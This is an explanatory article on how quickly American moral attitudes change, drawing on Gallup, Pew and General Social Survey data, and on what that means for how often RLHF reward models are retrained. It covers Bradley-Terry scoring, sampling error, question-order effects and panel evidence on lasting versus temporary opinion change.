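# How Fast Public Moral Attitudes Change, and How Often AI Reward Models Are Updated

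## Moral attitudes in surveys and preference labels in reward models

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, train them partly using human judgment. People read two replies to the same request and mark the better one, and each recorded choice is called a preference label. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these labels, then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

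Some preference labels reflect moral judgments made at a particular time, and moral attitudes keep changing afterward. Gallup (2026) found that 40% of US adults considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable in 2001, 71% in 2022 and 62% in May 2026. A developer who trained a separate reward model on labels from each of those years might have ended up with three models that scored the same reply quite differently.

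A reward model's refresh cycle is the time between successive rounds of label collection and retraining. The language model keeps norms that most people have since dropped if the cycle is too long, and learns short-lived opinions if the cycle is too short and the newest labels dominate. Which error is more serious depends on how much of the movement in moral attitudes is lasting change, which persists over several later rounds of a survey, and how much is opinion swing, which mostly reverses within a few months or years. Long-running surveys are the best record of these changes.

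### Three surveys that repeat their questions

Every May since 2001, Gallup has telephoned a random sample of about 1,000 American adults for its Values and Beliefs poll. Interviewers ask whether the respondent personally believes each behaviour on a list to be "morally acceptable or morally wrong". The list had 20 behaviours in the round reported in Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*.

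NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run the General Social Survey since 1972, at first every year and now every two years, according to NORC's *The General Social Survey*. NORC's *Public Attitudes Toward Homosexuality* (2011) reprints one of the survey's moral questions, which asks whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are "always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes, or not wrong at all".

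The World Values Survey (2025) has collected data from more than 120 countries over about 40 years. It runs in waves that each take several years, and the eighth began in January 2024. Respondents rate how justifiable an action is by choosing a number on a card, from 1 for never to 10 for always.

Differences between two rounds of these surveys include sampling error, the variation that comes from questioning a sample instead of everyone. Gallup reads each moral item to only about 750 of its respondents and reports a margin of error of plus or minus five percentage points.

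### How choices become scores

A reward model takes a request and a reply and returns one number. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023), developers usually start from an existing language model and add or alter its final layer so that it returns a score instead of predicting the next word. Human labels contain only choices, so developers need a rule that connects those choices to scores.

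The standard rule comes from a 1952 article on paired comparisons by the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry. Write r(a) for the score of reply a and r(b) for the score of reply b. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that a person prefers a:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose reply a scores 1.2 and reply b scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and the sigmoid of 0.8 is about 0.69, so the model predicts that about 69 people in 100 would choose a. Scores of 5.2 and 4.4 give the same prediction because the probability depends only on the difference, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

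Training estimates the scores from people's choices. For each label, the developer computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reply the person chose. With a difference of 0.8, the penalty is 0.37 for a label favouring a and 1.17 for one favouring b. The training algorithm then adjusts the scores to lower the total penalty. Each label for a raises the difference by an amount proportional to 0.31, the probability the model gave to b, and each label for b lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.69. These changes cancel out when 69 labels in 100 favour a.

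In general, if a share p of the labels favours reply a, the score difference settles at the log of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)). *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) writes the model in this form. Real datasets seldom hold a hundred labels on one pair of replies, so the reward model fits its scores to labels from many similar pairs.

### A formula without a date

Moral attitudes can affect preference labels even when the request is ordinary. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) includes an invented exchange in which a user asks "What is a family?" and the model answers that it is a man and a woman who get married and have children. A second reply might also mention same-sex couples, single parents and couples without children. Someone choosing between the two may be considering accuracy or completeness, but may also be considering whether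 those households deserve to be called families. Americans are divided on that. In May 2026, 65% told Gallup that the law should recognise same-sex marriages, and 58% said having a baby outside marriage was morally acceptable.

Suppose that 100 people compared the two replies in 2022 and 71 preferred the broader one, and that 100 others compared them in 2026 and 62 preferred it. (These shares are Gallup's figures on gay or lesbian relations, used only for illustration. Real labels would be unlikely to match a poll so closely.) The 2022 labels alone would put the broader reply ahead by 0.90, and the 2026 labels alone by 0.49. Pooling them gives 133 choices out of 200 and a difference of 0.69, which doesn't match either year's.

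The pooled figure would also be 0.69 if the order were reversed, with 62 in 2022 and 71 in 2026. Rising and falling acceptance produce the same reward model because the formula does not include dates. The training data usually doesn't include them either. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* defines the standard training record as a request, a chosen reply and a rejected reply. The training algorithm therefore has no access to label age, the time between the making of a label and the use of a model trained on it, unless the developer adds it. Methods that do so depart from the standard model.

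The Bradley-Terry model has one score difference for each pair of replies and treats every departure from it as chance, including disagreement between the two years. Someone who chose the narrower reply in 2026 because public attitudes had changed counts the same as someone who chose it in 2022 because they were tired or clicked the wrong button. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns more generally that pooling many people's comparisons yields a single score that depends on whom the developer sampled and how the developer combined their answers, not a neutral "human preference". The score also depends on when the developer sampled them.

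Practitioners know that preference labels can change over time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this "annotator drift" among the common sources of error in preference data, and suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits to counter it. This treats the change as a fault in the annotators who make the labels, which it often will be. But a calibration task needs an agreed answer, and if that answer dates from 2022, the task would pull annotators back towards the views of 2022.

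### A view about an act, a choice between two texts

Survey answers and preference labels are easy to mistake for the same thing because they are collected in similar ways. In both cases, a person gives a judgment on one day, in a format someone else has fixed, and an analyst combines it with many others.

Survey answers and preference labels also depend on how the question is presented. In May 2004, when Gallup asked about same-sex marriage after other questions about gay rights and relations, 42% of respondents favoured legal recognition. In four polls from February to July of that year without those earlier questions, between 32% and 36% did. Differences in timing and wording may explain a little of the gap, but the earlier questions probably explain most of it. Gallup now asks the core questions of each poll in the same order and the same month every year, so that such effects are not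 mistaken for trends. Similar effects can influence annotators. Lambert and colleagues mention the visual layout of the choices and the effect of labelling many examples in a row.

Gallup asks respondents for their view of an act and tells them to set aside whether it should be legal, whereas an annotator chooses between two texts that may differ in length, tone and facts as well as moral slant. Someone who disapproves of gay relationships may still prefer the broader definition of a family because it better describes how people live, and someone who approves of them may prefer the narrower one because it is shorter. A label is therefore only indirect evidence of a moral attitude, and a nine-point fall in a poll need not produce an equal fall in labels.

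Lambert and colleagues write that developers generally give annotators detailed guidance on which styles or values to prioritise, and they ask whether professional annotators follow that guidance or their own convictions. If annotators follow the guidance, labels can change when a company rewrites it, even if public opinion hasn't changed, or stay the same for years while opinion moves. Gallup draws its respondents at random and weights the results to match the adult population, whereas developers choose which annotators to hire.

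Pairwise labels also leave less room for doubt than survey answers. Gallup records "depends on situation", "not a moral issue" and "no opinion" when people volunteer them, but a pairwise label has a winner and a loser, so an annotator without an opinion must still choose. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, think that this hides a serious problem. They draw on a long line of survey research, beginning with a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. He found that on several political issues, the answers people gave at different times correlated only weakly, as though many of them had no settled opinion.

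Ghafouri and colleagues took two datasets of human ratings and removed the annotators whose answers were least consistent. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These shifts came from changing whose answers counted, not from any change in public morals. Anyone comparing labels from 2022 and 2026 has to rule out such differences before attributing what remains to moral change. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that many labels probably do rest on stable preferences, especially where one reply is plainly better, but they have doubts about contested and value-laden judgments, which are the ones at issue here.

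The last difference between surveys and preference labels, and the most important one for the refresh cycle, is in how they are dated. Gallup prints the interview dates beside every figure and marks the years in which the wording changed (until 2004 the item read "homosexual behavior"). Even careful archives are sometimes imprecise about dates. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) assigns a whole wave of international surveys to the wave's last year, so interviews from 2017 appear as 2022. Imprecise dates are still enough to draw a trend line, but a file of preference pairs with no dates is not.

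### Early warnings about fixing the values of one moment

The worry that a language model might preserve the morals of its training period predates the chatbots that made RLHF famous. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, discussed it as "value lock-in". They argued that a model trained on the language of one period risks enshrining temporary norms, and they called the result "frozen moments", a phrase borrowed from the theorist Donna Haraway. One of their examples was the pronoun for doctors and lawyers, which was once "he" by default and is now often "she" or "they".

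They were writing about the text from which language models learn to predict words and did not discuss preference labels. Their argument extends easily to labels, which also come from one period, but their evidence extends less well. The main empirical result they cited, by Lazaridou and others in 2021, was that models perform worse on text from a later period than their training data, and that newer data helped but larger models did not solve the problem. That result concerns predicting language and does not establish that a reward model's moral scores become outdated at any particular rate.

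Weidinger and colleagues also described a feedback loop in which people pick up a model's norms in their own language and so pass them into the next model's data. If that happens with moral judgments, new labels would be less independent of the old reward model than they look, and collecting them would correct less than a developer might hope.

In 2023, Lambert and colleagues applied this point to reward models. Reinforcement learning was developed on games and control problems, where the reward is stable, so a won game is worth the same whenever someone plays it. Human preferences, they wrote, "constantly drift". They separated the assumptions of RLHF that have some grounding in theory from those that are only presumed in practice. In the second group they put the belief that shifts in preferences over time do not harm a reward model as a training target. They did not measure any such harm,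 but they objected that developers relied on the belief without having tested it.

Later work has made this criticism more specific. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) objects that RLHF treats preferences as stable judgments that people can give on the spot, before they know how the advice turned out. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) objects that researchers typically ask people about moral choices in a single session, then train on the answers as if they would hold later.

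Most of these warnings support updating more often, and Weidinger and colleagues say a model must be "continually updated" unless its makers mean it to represent one community and time. Gallup's results give a reason for some caution. The share of people who found gay or lesbian relations acceptable reached 71% in May 2022, the highest figure since the question began, and was 64% a year later. A developer who had rushed to collect labels that spring would have caught the peak and could not have known it from the labels alone. Detecting a peak requires asking people the same questions again later, as the surveys do by design. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend something similar for preference data, repeating items across sessions to see which answers stay the same.

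## American opinion, 1996 to 2026: a lasting rise, a one-year swing and an unsettled fall

Gallup first asked Americans in March 1996 whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages, and 27% said it should. By May 2022 the share was 71%. Acceptance of gay or lesbian relations, which Gallup has measured every year since 2001, rose almost as far. In Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*, a review from 2025, the company's senior scientist Frank Newport counts this among the largest increases for any behaviour on the list. These are selected readings from Gallup's full series:

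| May of | Gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable | Same-sex marriage should be legally valid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 (March) | not asked | 27% |
| 2001 | 40% | not asked |
| 2004 | 42% | 42% |
| 2008 | 48% | 40% |
| 2012 | 54% | 50% |
| 2016 | 60% | 61% |
| 2020 | 66% | 67% |
| 2022 | 71% | 71% |
| 2023 | 64% | 71% |
| 2024 | 64% | 69% |
| 2025 | 64% | 68% |
| 2026 | 62% | 65% |

Acceptance of gay or lesbian relations rose by 31 points in the 21 years to 2022, or about 1.5 points a year. Support for same-sex marriage rose by 44 points in 26 years, or about 1.7 points a year. Both rates depend heavily on the first and last polls, and 2022 was a record high, so they could exaggerate the speed. The rate for gay or lesbian relations doesn't, because a straight line fitted by least squares to all 22 readings from 2001 to 2022 also rises by 1.5 points a year. No reading is much more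 than three points from that line, and the 2022 reading is almost exactly on it.

Support for same-sex marriage rose less evenly. It was 40% in 2009, no higher than in 2004, and then rose 27 points by 2018. That rate of three points a year is the fastest sustained change in either series. Gallup changed the wording along the way, from marriages "between homosexuals" to marriages between same-sex couples, but this seems to have had little effect on the results. In May 2006 it asked each half of the sample a different version, and 39% favoured recognition under the old wording and 42% under the new.

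Opinion on most other behaviours moved much more slowly. Newport reports that acceptance of extramarital affairs was 7% in 2001 and 8% in 2025, while acceptance of polygamy rose from 7% to 21%, or 0.6 points a year. Acceptance of medical testing on animals fell from almost two-thirds to a little under half, roughly 0.7 points a year.

Multiplying these speeds by a preference label's age roughly estimates how far public opinion has moved since an annotator made the label. After three years, the shift would be four or five points for gay relations at the pre-2022 pace, about two for polygamy, and almost zero for affairs. Gallup surveys new people each year, so its data can't show whether individuals changed their minds or younger generations replaced older ones. The General Social Survey is better suited to answering that question.

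### Falling acceptance among Republicans

Acceptance of gay or lesbian relations has not recovered from its seven-point drop in May 2023. Support for same-sex marriage held at 71% that year, then slipped to 69%, 68% and 65%. If acceptance of gay or lesbian relations had continued its earlier trend, it would have reached about 77% in 2026, 15 points above what Gallup found.

Most of the fall was among Republicans. In 2022, 56% of them called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable. Gallup's *Fewer in U.S. Say Same-Sex Relations Morally Acceptable* reported 41% a year later, and Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reported 35%, about the same as between 2005 and 2014. From 2022 to 2026, the share fell eight points among independents, to 64%, and barely changed among Democrats, at 81%. Over the same period, support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% to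 37% among Republicans and by six points, to 67%, among independents. Democratic support was 87% in both years.

A sample with about 28% Republicans, 38% independents and 34% Democrats would reproduce Gallup's 2026 totals on gay relations, marriage and changing one's gender. Assuming that mix, Republicans account for about six points of the nine-point fall in acceptance of gay relations, and independents for the other three. Some people change party, so the Republicans of 2026 aren't all the same people as those of 2022, but party switching alone could not have lowered the national figure.

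Gallup mentions that conservative leaders have pushed back against diversity programmes over the same period. That may be part of the explanation, but the polls show only that the two happened together.

Acceptance of changing one's gender has fallen too, from 46% in 2021, when Gallup first asked, to 38% in 2026. The decline averaged 1.6 points a year, about as fast as acceptance of gay relations once rose. Among Republicans, acceptance fell from 22% to 5%.

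All four readings on gay relations since 2022 have been at least seven points below that year's, so a single unusual sample in 2023 can't explain the fall. Acceptance of gay relations has lost nine of the 31 points it had gained since 2001, and support for same-sex marriage has lost six of the 44 it had gained.

Another interpretation of the same numbers is that acceptance of gay relations levelled off in the late 2010s, apart from a brief rise in 2021 and 2022. Gallup's four results from 2017 to 2020 average 65%, and the four from 2023 to 2026 average 63.5%. On this interpretation, Americans have stopped becoming more accepting rather than turned against gay relations.

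Pew Research Center's polls provide an independent check on Gallup's, with larger samples. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who called homosexual behaviour morally wrong rose from 34% in December 2017 to 41% in May 2025. Gallup's figure was 33% in both years, so Pew found a decline in acceptance that Gallup did not.

The difference may come from the answer choices. Pew lets people choose "not a moral issue", and the share who did so fell from 44% in 2017 to 37% in 2025. The share choosing "morally acceptable" hardly changed (22%, then 21%). Gallup doesn't offer "not a moral issue", and only about 1% of its respondents volunteer it, so most people without a strong view have to choose a side. Pew didn't ask its question between 2017 and 2025, so its data can't show whether opinion peaked in 2022.

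### How far apart two polls must be

Each of Gallup's moral items has a five-point margin of error, so in about 95 of every 100 samples the result should be within five points of the answer Gallup would get by questioning every adult. A simple random sample of the same size, about 750 people, would have a margin of 3.6 points. Gallup's margin is wider because it weights the answers to match the population, which makes some people's answers count more than others'. Its 750 respondents give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 380.

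Comparing two polls involves two such errors. They are independent, so they will seldom both be large and in opposite directions, and the margin for the difference is less than ten points:

√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1

So two readings must differ by about seven points before an analyst can say, at the usual 95% level, that opinion has changed. At 1.5 points a year, a change of that size takes 4.7 years. The marriage question now goes to the full sample of about 1,000, with a margin of four points, so two readings must differ by 5.7 points. At 1.7 points a year, that takes a little over three years.

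Even this is optimistic, because the test would detect a true change of exactly seven points only about half the time. Using all the annual polls helps a little. A line fitted to five yearly polls can detect a steady trend of about 1.6 points a year, but if only the first and last polls were compared, the trend would have to be nearly 1.8 points a year.

A single year's change is mostly noise. Suppose acceptance rises by 1.5 points between one May and the next. The difference between the two polls has a standard error, the typical size of a chance error, of about 3.6 points, so there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the second poll will be lower even though opinion has risen. Gallup's figure for acceptance of gay relations fell about that often, in seven of the 21 year-to-year comparisons between 2001 and 2022. One of those falls, from 67% in 2018 to 63% in 2019, could have looked like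 the start of a backlash, but by 2021 the figure was 69%.

Over those years, the readings were typically about 1.8 points from the fitted line, no more than sampling error alone would produce with 750 respondents. Any swings in opinion on gay relations before 2022 were therefore too small to detect.

### Question order in the spring of 2004

The margin of error covers only sampling error. It does not cover the effect of the questions that come before.

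The share of Americans telling Gallup that same-sex marriages should be legally valid rose from 33% in early March 2004 to 42% in early May. Moore (2004), in *Revisiting Gay Marriage vs. Civil Unions*, considered the effect of question order and judged the increase to be real. A Pew experiment in autumn 2003 had found that people were more likely to favour civil unions, which give couples some of the rights of marriage, when asked about marriage first.

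So in May, Gallup asked half the sample about marriage first and the other half about civil unions first. Support for marriage was 42% when it came first and 35% when it came second. Support for civil unions was 49% when it came first and 56% when it came second. Moore's explanation was that many people saw civil unions as a substitute for marriage, so they felt less need to back marriage after backing civil unions, and were more willing to back civil unions after opposing marriage.

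Moore then compared the two polls in which marriage had come first, March and May, and concluded that support had risen by nine points. But the May poll was the annual Values and Beliefs survey, which included earlier questions about gay rights that probably raised support. The March poll had no such questions. Some of the rise may have been real, but if so it had faded by July, when Gallup found 32% support without those questions.

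A swing Gallup reported the previous year may have a similar explanation. Support for civil unions was 49% in May 2003, 40% in July and 49% again in May 2004. Gallup (2004) described the July figure as an apparent backlash against a Supreme Court decision striking down a Texas law against sodomy. But both 49% readings came from Values and Beliefs polls, and the 40% came from a different poll. Support in 2002 was 45% in April and 46% in the May Values and Beliefs poll, which is some evidence against a difference between polls as the explanation, since the effect on this question can't always have been large.

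A nine-point effect of question order equals six years of the trend in acceptance of gay relations. *Using randomization to learn about framing effects on LGBTQ rights questions* reports a more recent effect of similar size. In a single survey in April 2019, answers on whether businesses may refuse service differed by 8 to 10 points depending on the surrounding questions.

### Moral values and the White House

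Every May, Gallup also asks whether the state of moral values in the country is getting better or worse. The share answering "getting better" was 12% in 2023, 14% in 2024, 29% in 2025 and 15% in 2026. The 2025 rise and the 2026 fall are both far too large to be sampling error, and the fall reversed almost all of the rise.

Shifts within each party account for most of this. Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Moral Values Hits New Low* reports that 97% of Republicans thought values were getting worse in 2023. That fell to 39% after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, then rose to 67% by May 2026. Democrats had become more positive when Joe Biden took office. Baptist News Global, quoting Gallup's 2021 report, says a record 46% of Democrats thought values were improving. A year earlier, two-thirds had said they were getting worse.

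Movements like these may not show up in national totals. The share of all Americans who said "getting better" was 27% in 2020 and 28% in 2021. But Democrats became much more optimistic between those years, so other Americans must have become less optimistic by a similar amount.

Gallup's series has earlier spikes of the same kind. The share was 16% in May 2004, 27% that November, just after George W. Bush won re-election, and 16% again the following May. It rose from 11% to 21% when Barack Obama took office, then dropped to 14% in 2010. But it fell from 20% in 2016 to 16% in 2017, after Trump first took office, so not every new president has this effect. The 26 readings since 2002 average 19% and show no long-term trend.

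Party control doesn't explain why the optimism of 2025 faded so quickly, since Trump was still president in May 2026. Optimism may fade after the first months of a presidency, as it did in 2010 and 2022. But pessimism also rose among people who did not support Trump. The share of Democrats who rated the country's moral values as poor rose by 11 points between 2025 and 2026, to 59%, and the share of Republicans rose by 17 points, to 54%. For the first time in Gallup's series, majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated the country's moral values as poor.

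This question asks people to judge the country rather than particular acts. In the same poll in which "getting better" doubled, Americans' views of the 20 behaviours hardly changed. Gallup's *Adultery, Cloning Still Seen as Most Immoral Behaviors* (2025) found modest changes only on abortion and changing one's gender. So the swing isn't evidence that moral judgments about acts are volatile. But some preference labels depend on impressions of society, as when an annotator compares two answers about whether the country is in moral decline. These labels could change quickly after an election.

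### Support for Black Lives Matter

Gallup's yearly readings show that the optimism of 2025 faded within 12 months, but not how soon. Pew Research Center tracked a different swing at shorter intervals. Its *Views of Race, Policing and Black Lives Matter* (2025) reports that 67% of Americans supported the Black Lives Matter movement in June 2020, weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Support had fallen to 55% by September, and Pew's *Support for Black Lives Matter declined after George Floyd protests* reports 55% again a year later. Support was 51% in 2023 and 52% in February 2025.

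These readings allow an estimate of the swing's half-life, the time after which its size has fallen by half. Assume that support was returning to a long-run level L and that the excess above L shrank by the same proportion each month. Then

support after t months = L + (67 − L) × 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life in months. If L is 52%, the excess was 15 points in June and 3 in September. A fall to one-fifth of the original size takes about 2.3 halvings, and three months divided by 2.3 gives a half-life of about 1.3 months. If L is 51%, the excess fell from 16 points to 4, which is exactly two halvings, and the half-life is 1.5 months. Allowing a couple of points of sampling error in the September figure would widen the range to something like one to two months.

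The model is too simple to fit the later readings. With a half-life of 1.3 months, almost none of the excess should have remained by September 2021, but support was still three points above 52%. Support seems to have fallen quickly by about 12 points over the summer of 2020, then by another three or four over the next few years. Whatever the value of L, most of the excess had gone within three months.

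A yearly survey could have missed the whole swing. Gallup's 2020 Values and Beliefs interviews ended on 13 May, 12 days before George Floyd's death, and the next round began in May 2021. Preference labels that annotators gave on the subject in June 2020 could have been out of date by September.

Support for Black Lives Matter also changed much more than opinion on the broader question of equal rights. The share of Americans who said the country hadn't gone far enough on equal rights for Black people was 45% in 2019, 49% in September 2020 and 43% in 2025. Timing may explain some of the difference. Support for the movement had already dropped a long way by September, and opinion on the broader question may also have peaked in June, when Pew didn't ask it. Still, attitudes to a movement in the news may well swing more than attitudes to the principle behind it.

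### The falls of May 2026

Between May 2025 and May 2026, acceptance of five of Gallup's 20 behaviours fell by six to nine points. Zeale (2026), a news site, gives both years' figures for all five. The last column below shows the smallest fall that would stand out from sampling error. It is calculated in the same way as the seven-point threshold but adjusted for each behaviour, because sampling error is smaller when nearly everyone agrees.

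| Behaviour | 2025 | 2026 | Fall | Smallest fall that stands out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Having a baby outside marriage | 67% | 58% | 9 | 6.8 |
| Using birth control | 90% | 83% | 7 | 4.8 |
| Cloning animals | 34% | 27% | 7 | 6.5 |
| Gambling | 63% | 57% | 6 | 6.9 |
| Sex between teenagers | 41% | 35% | 6 | 6.9 |

The falls for gambling and teenage sex are slightly too small to pass this test, but Gallup calls all five falls significant. All five would pass a test that ignored the effect of weighting, because its threshold would be about five points.

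Testing 20 behaviours at the 95% level should produce about one false alarm a year. Five changes in one year, all of them falls, would be very unlikely by chance if the 20 results were independent. They aren't, because Gallup draws the respondents for every item from the same sample of 1,001 people. If that sample included too many people with strict moral views, several figures would fall together. Gallup weights its sample by age, education, party and several other characteristics, which limits this risk, but it doesn't weight by religious observance.

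For three of the five behaviours, the fall in 2026 continued an earlier decline, which makes a full recovery less likely. Acceptance of gambling had already fallen from 71% in 2022 to 63% in 2025. Acceptance of teenage sex rose from 32% in 2013 to 46% in 2022, then fell to 35% by 2026. Acceptance of having a baby outside marriage was at least 70% in 2023.

Acceptance of birth control and animal cloning had been fairly steady until 2026, so there is less reason to expect their falls to last. However, Pew's figures give some reason to take the change on birth control seriously. Evans and Corichi report that the share of Americans who called contraceptives morally wrong rose from 4% in 2016 to 8% in March 2025. Two months later, Gallup still found that 90% considered birth control morally acceptable, so if attitudes were already changing, the change had not yet appeared in Gallup's results.

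The reasons for the falls are also unclear. Axios' *Americans' morals hit a puritanical streak* (2026) links them to a Republican resurgence, a return to religion among young men and a backlash against LGBTQ+ gains. Gallup's figures by party fit this explanation poorly. Among independents, acceptance of divorce fell by 14 points in a year, and acceptance of gambling and of having a baby outside marriage each fell by 13. Republicans became 15 points less accepting of teenage sex but 12 points more accepting of divorce. The national fall in acceptance of cloning animals came largely from Democrats, among whom it fell by 13 points.

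Acceptance of the death penalty and of medical testing on animals also reached record lows, although Republicans accept both more than Democrats do. A stricter attitude to sex and family life would not explain these lows.

Even these party figures are uncertain. If each party group made up a third of the 750 people asked about a behaviour, its margin of error would be about nine points, and two years' readings would have to differ by about 12 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. Several of the changes Gallup reports within parties are smaller than that. The 21-point fall in Republican acceptance of gay relations since 2022 is much larger, and it built up over several Gallup polls.

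A lasting change in opinion and a temporary swing look the same in their first year. Gallup recorded a seven-point fall in acceptance of gay relations in 2023, and acceptance stayed down. It also recorded a four-point fall in 2019, which disappeared within two years and was probably sampling error.

The size of the 2026 falls is a reason to expect at least some recovery. They were six to nine points in a year, at least four times the long-run speed of the change on gay relations. They are also the five largest falls in a list of 20, and the largest falls tend to be ones that chance has exaggerated. But the same reasoning applied after 2023, and there was no recovery.

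In 2025, when acceptance of many behaviours had levelled off or begun to fall, Newport wrote that some ups and downs are temporary and others are the start of a longer trend, and that Gallup didn't yet have "firm answers" about which these were. He advised noting the recent shifts and continuing to monitor them. Acceptance of having a baby outside marriage was 67% that year, slightly lower than two or three years earlier, and fell to 58% in the next poll.

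One more poll may not settle the matter either. If a May 2027 poll found that 62% of Americans accepted having a baby outside marriage, the figure would be four points higher than in 2026 and five points lower than in 2025. Chance alone can produce gaps of up to seven points, so the result would fit a recovery and a lasting fall equally well.

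## The General Social Survey: whether individuals change their minds or generations replace each other

The long rise in acceptance of gay relations could have happened because many people who disapproved changed their minds, or because they died while younger people with other views reached adulthood, a process called cohort replacement. The difference matters for how often to update a reward model, because cohort replacement is slow and steady, while people can change their minds quickly and change them back.

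From 2006 to 2014, the General Social Survey included three panels that can help separate changes in individuals' views from the replacement of one generation by another. In each panel, interviewers questioned the same adults three times, about two years apart.

### Settled dispositions and active updating

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used these panels to compare two models of how a person arrives at an answer. An interviewer might ask the same person every two years whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who does not work.

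In the active updating model, people start from their last answer and adjust it for whatever has happened since:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t)

Here y(t) is the answer at interview t, and v(t) is the effect of everything new, such as a conversation, a news story or the birth of a child. Each adjusted answer becomes the starting point for the next one, so answers don't tend to return to an earlier value.

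In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline, U, that formed before the first interview:

y(t) = U + v(t)

News and mood can still move the answer on the day, but the effect is gone by the next interview.

Neither model limits how much answers vary. Someone with no real opinion who half guesses each time fits the settled model well, because the guesses scatter around the same average. "Settled" therefore means only that answers return to a baseline, not that the person holds a firm view.

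### Why two interviews are not enough

Suppose two invented respondents, Ruth and Daniel, answer the survey's question about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex, scored from 1 ("always wrong") to 4 ("not wrong at all"). Both answer 1 in 2008 and 3 in 2010. Ruth changed her mind after becoming friends with a gay colleague. Daniel's baseline stayed at 2, but he happened to answer one step below it in 2008 and one step above it in 2010.

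| | 2008 | 2010 | Best forecast for 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth (active updating) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Daniel (settled disposition) | 1 | 3 | 2 |

After two interviews, Ruth and Daniel have identical records. The best forecast of Ruth's third answer is her second, which replaced her first, while for Daniel it is the average of his two answers, because both are equally good evidence of his baseline. Daniel might still answer 3 again by chance, so one person's third answer is weak evidence and the test needs many respondents.

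The same reasoning applies to correlations. Suppose people's answers in 2008 and 2010 correlate at 0.7, which either model could produce. If everyone has a settled disposition, the answers from 2008 and 2012 should also correlate at 0.7, because people don't drift further from their baselines over time. If everyone updates, changes accumulate. If the answers from 2010 and 2012 also correlate at 0.7, the correlation between 2008 and 2012 would then fall to 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49.

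Kiley and Vaisey put both possibilities into one equation, which predicts the third answer from the first two:

expected y(3) = α + φβ · y(2) + (1 − φ)β · y(1)

The constant α allows the average answer to shift. The parameter β measures consistency, or how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and is 0 if people answer at random. The persistence parameter φ divides the predictive weight between the two earlier answers. They count equally when φ is 0.5, as the settled model implies, and only the second counts when φ is 1, as the updating model implies. If α is 0 and β is 1, answers of 1 and then 3 give a forecast of 2 when φ is 0.5 (Daniel) and 3 when φ is 1 (Ruth).

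A few respondents who make large, lasting changes can raise φ even if everyone else's changes fade, so φ does not measure the share of people who update.

### Results for 183 questions

Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to 183 items, most of them about attitudes and the rest about habits such as churchgoing. For each item they compared a version that let φ vary freely with one that fixed it at 0.5, using a criterion that balances fit against the number of parameters. The fixed version did better for 75 items (about 40%), including many on abortion, civil liberties, race and gender. For these items they found no evidence that anyone was updating. Most estimates of φ for the full set lay between 0.5 and 0.6.

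One of their examples is whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Its φ of 0.62 is higher than that of three-quarters of the items. Of the 2,259 people who answered it at all three interviews, 257 switched between the first and the second. If nobody had made a lasting change, about half of them (129) would have repeated their new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

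The real number of lasting changes is probably about twice as high. People who made a lasting change would all repeat the new answer, and half of those who switched temporarily would repeat it by chance. So 37 lasting changes and 220 temporary ones would produce the 147 repeats (37 plus 110). The lasting changes are still only 1.6% of the sample, and about six in seven of the switches were temporary.

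Kiley and Vaisey, using their own method of counting, conclude that fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change on most items, and no more than 5% did on any item. Even if these figures are also about half the true values, lasting change was still rare over four years.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021) found a similar result in a second test, using structural equation models, in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. These models are fitted to the averages, variances and covariances of all three answers. The earlier equation predicted only the third answer, so it made almost no use of people who gave the same answer twice and then a different one.

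The "more than 500 questions" in their abstract are 183 items, counted once for each panel they appeared in, which makes 536 sets of answers. A settled model fitted better in 71% of these and an updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. For the 176 items that appeared in all three panels, the settled model fitted better every time for 69. The updating model fitted better every time for only three: reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home. The gun result is a useful check on the method, since a gun usually stays in the house after someone buys it.

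The results for individual items are less certain. For 58 items, each model did best in at least one panel, and Vaisey and Kiley note that adding or removing a few respondents can reverse a result.

Both tests count mistakes as temporary changes of opinion. Someone who mishears a question and answers correctly two years later looks like someone who briefly changed their mind. This pushes φ towards 0.5 and may hide some real updating. People could also repeat earlier answers to seem consistent, even after changing their minds, but Kiley and Vaisey think answers varied too much for this to have had a major effect.

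### Which changes lasted, and at what age

Lasting change was most common where something outside the person had changed or helped sustain the new answer. People who start going to church or to a bar make friends there, which gives them a reason to continue. Changes of political party lasted more often than changes between "liberal" and "conservative", which people can make without anyone noticing.

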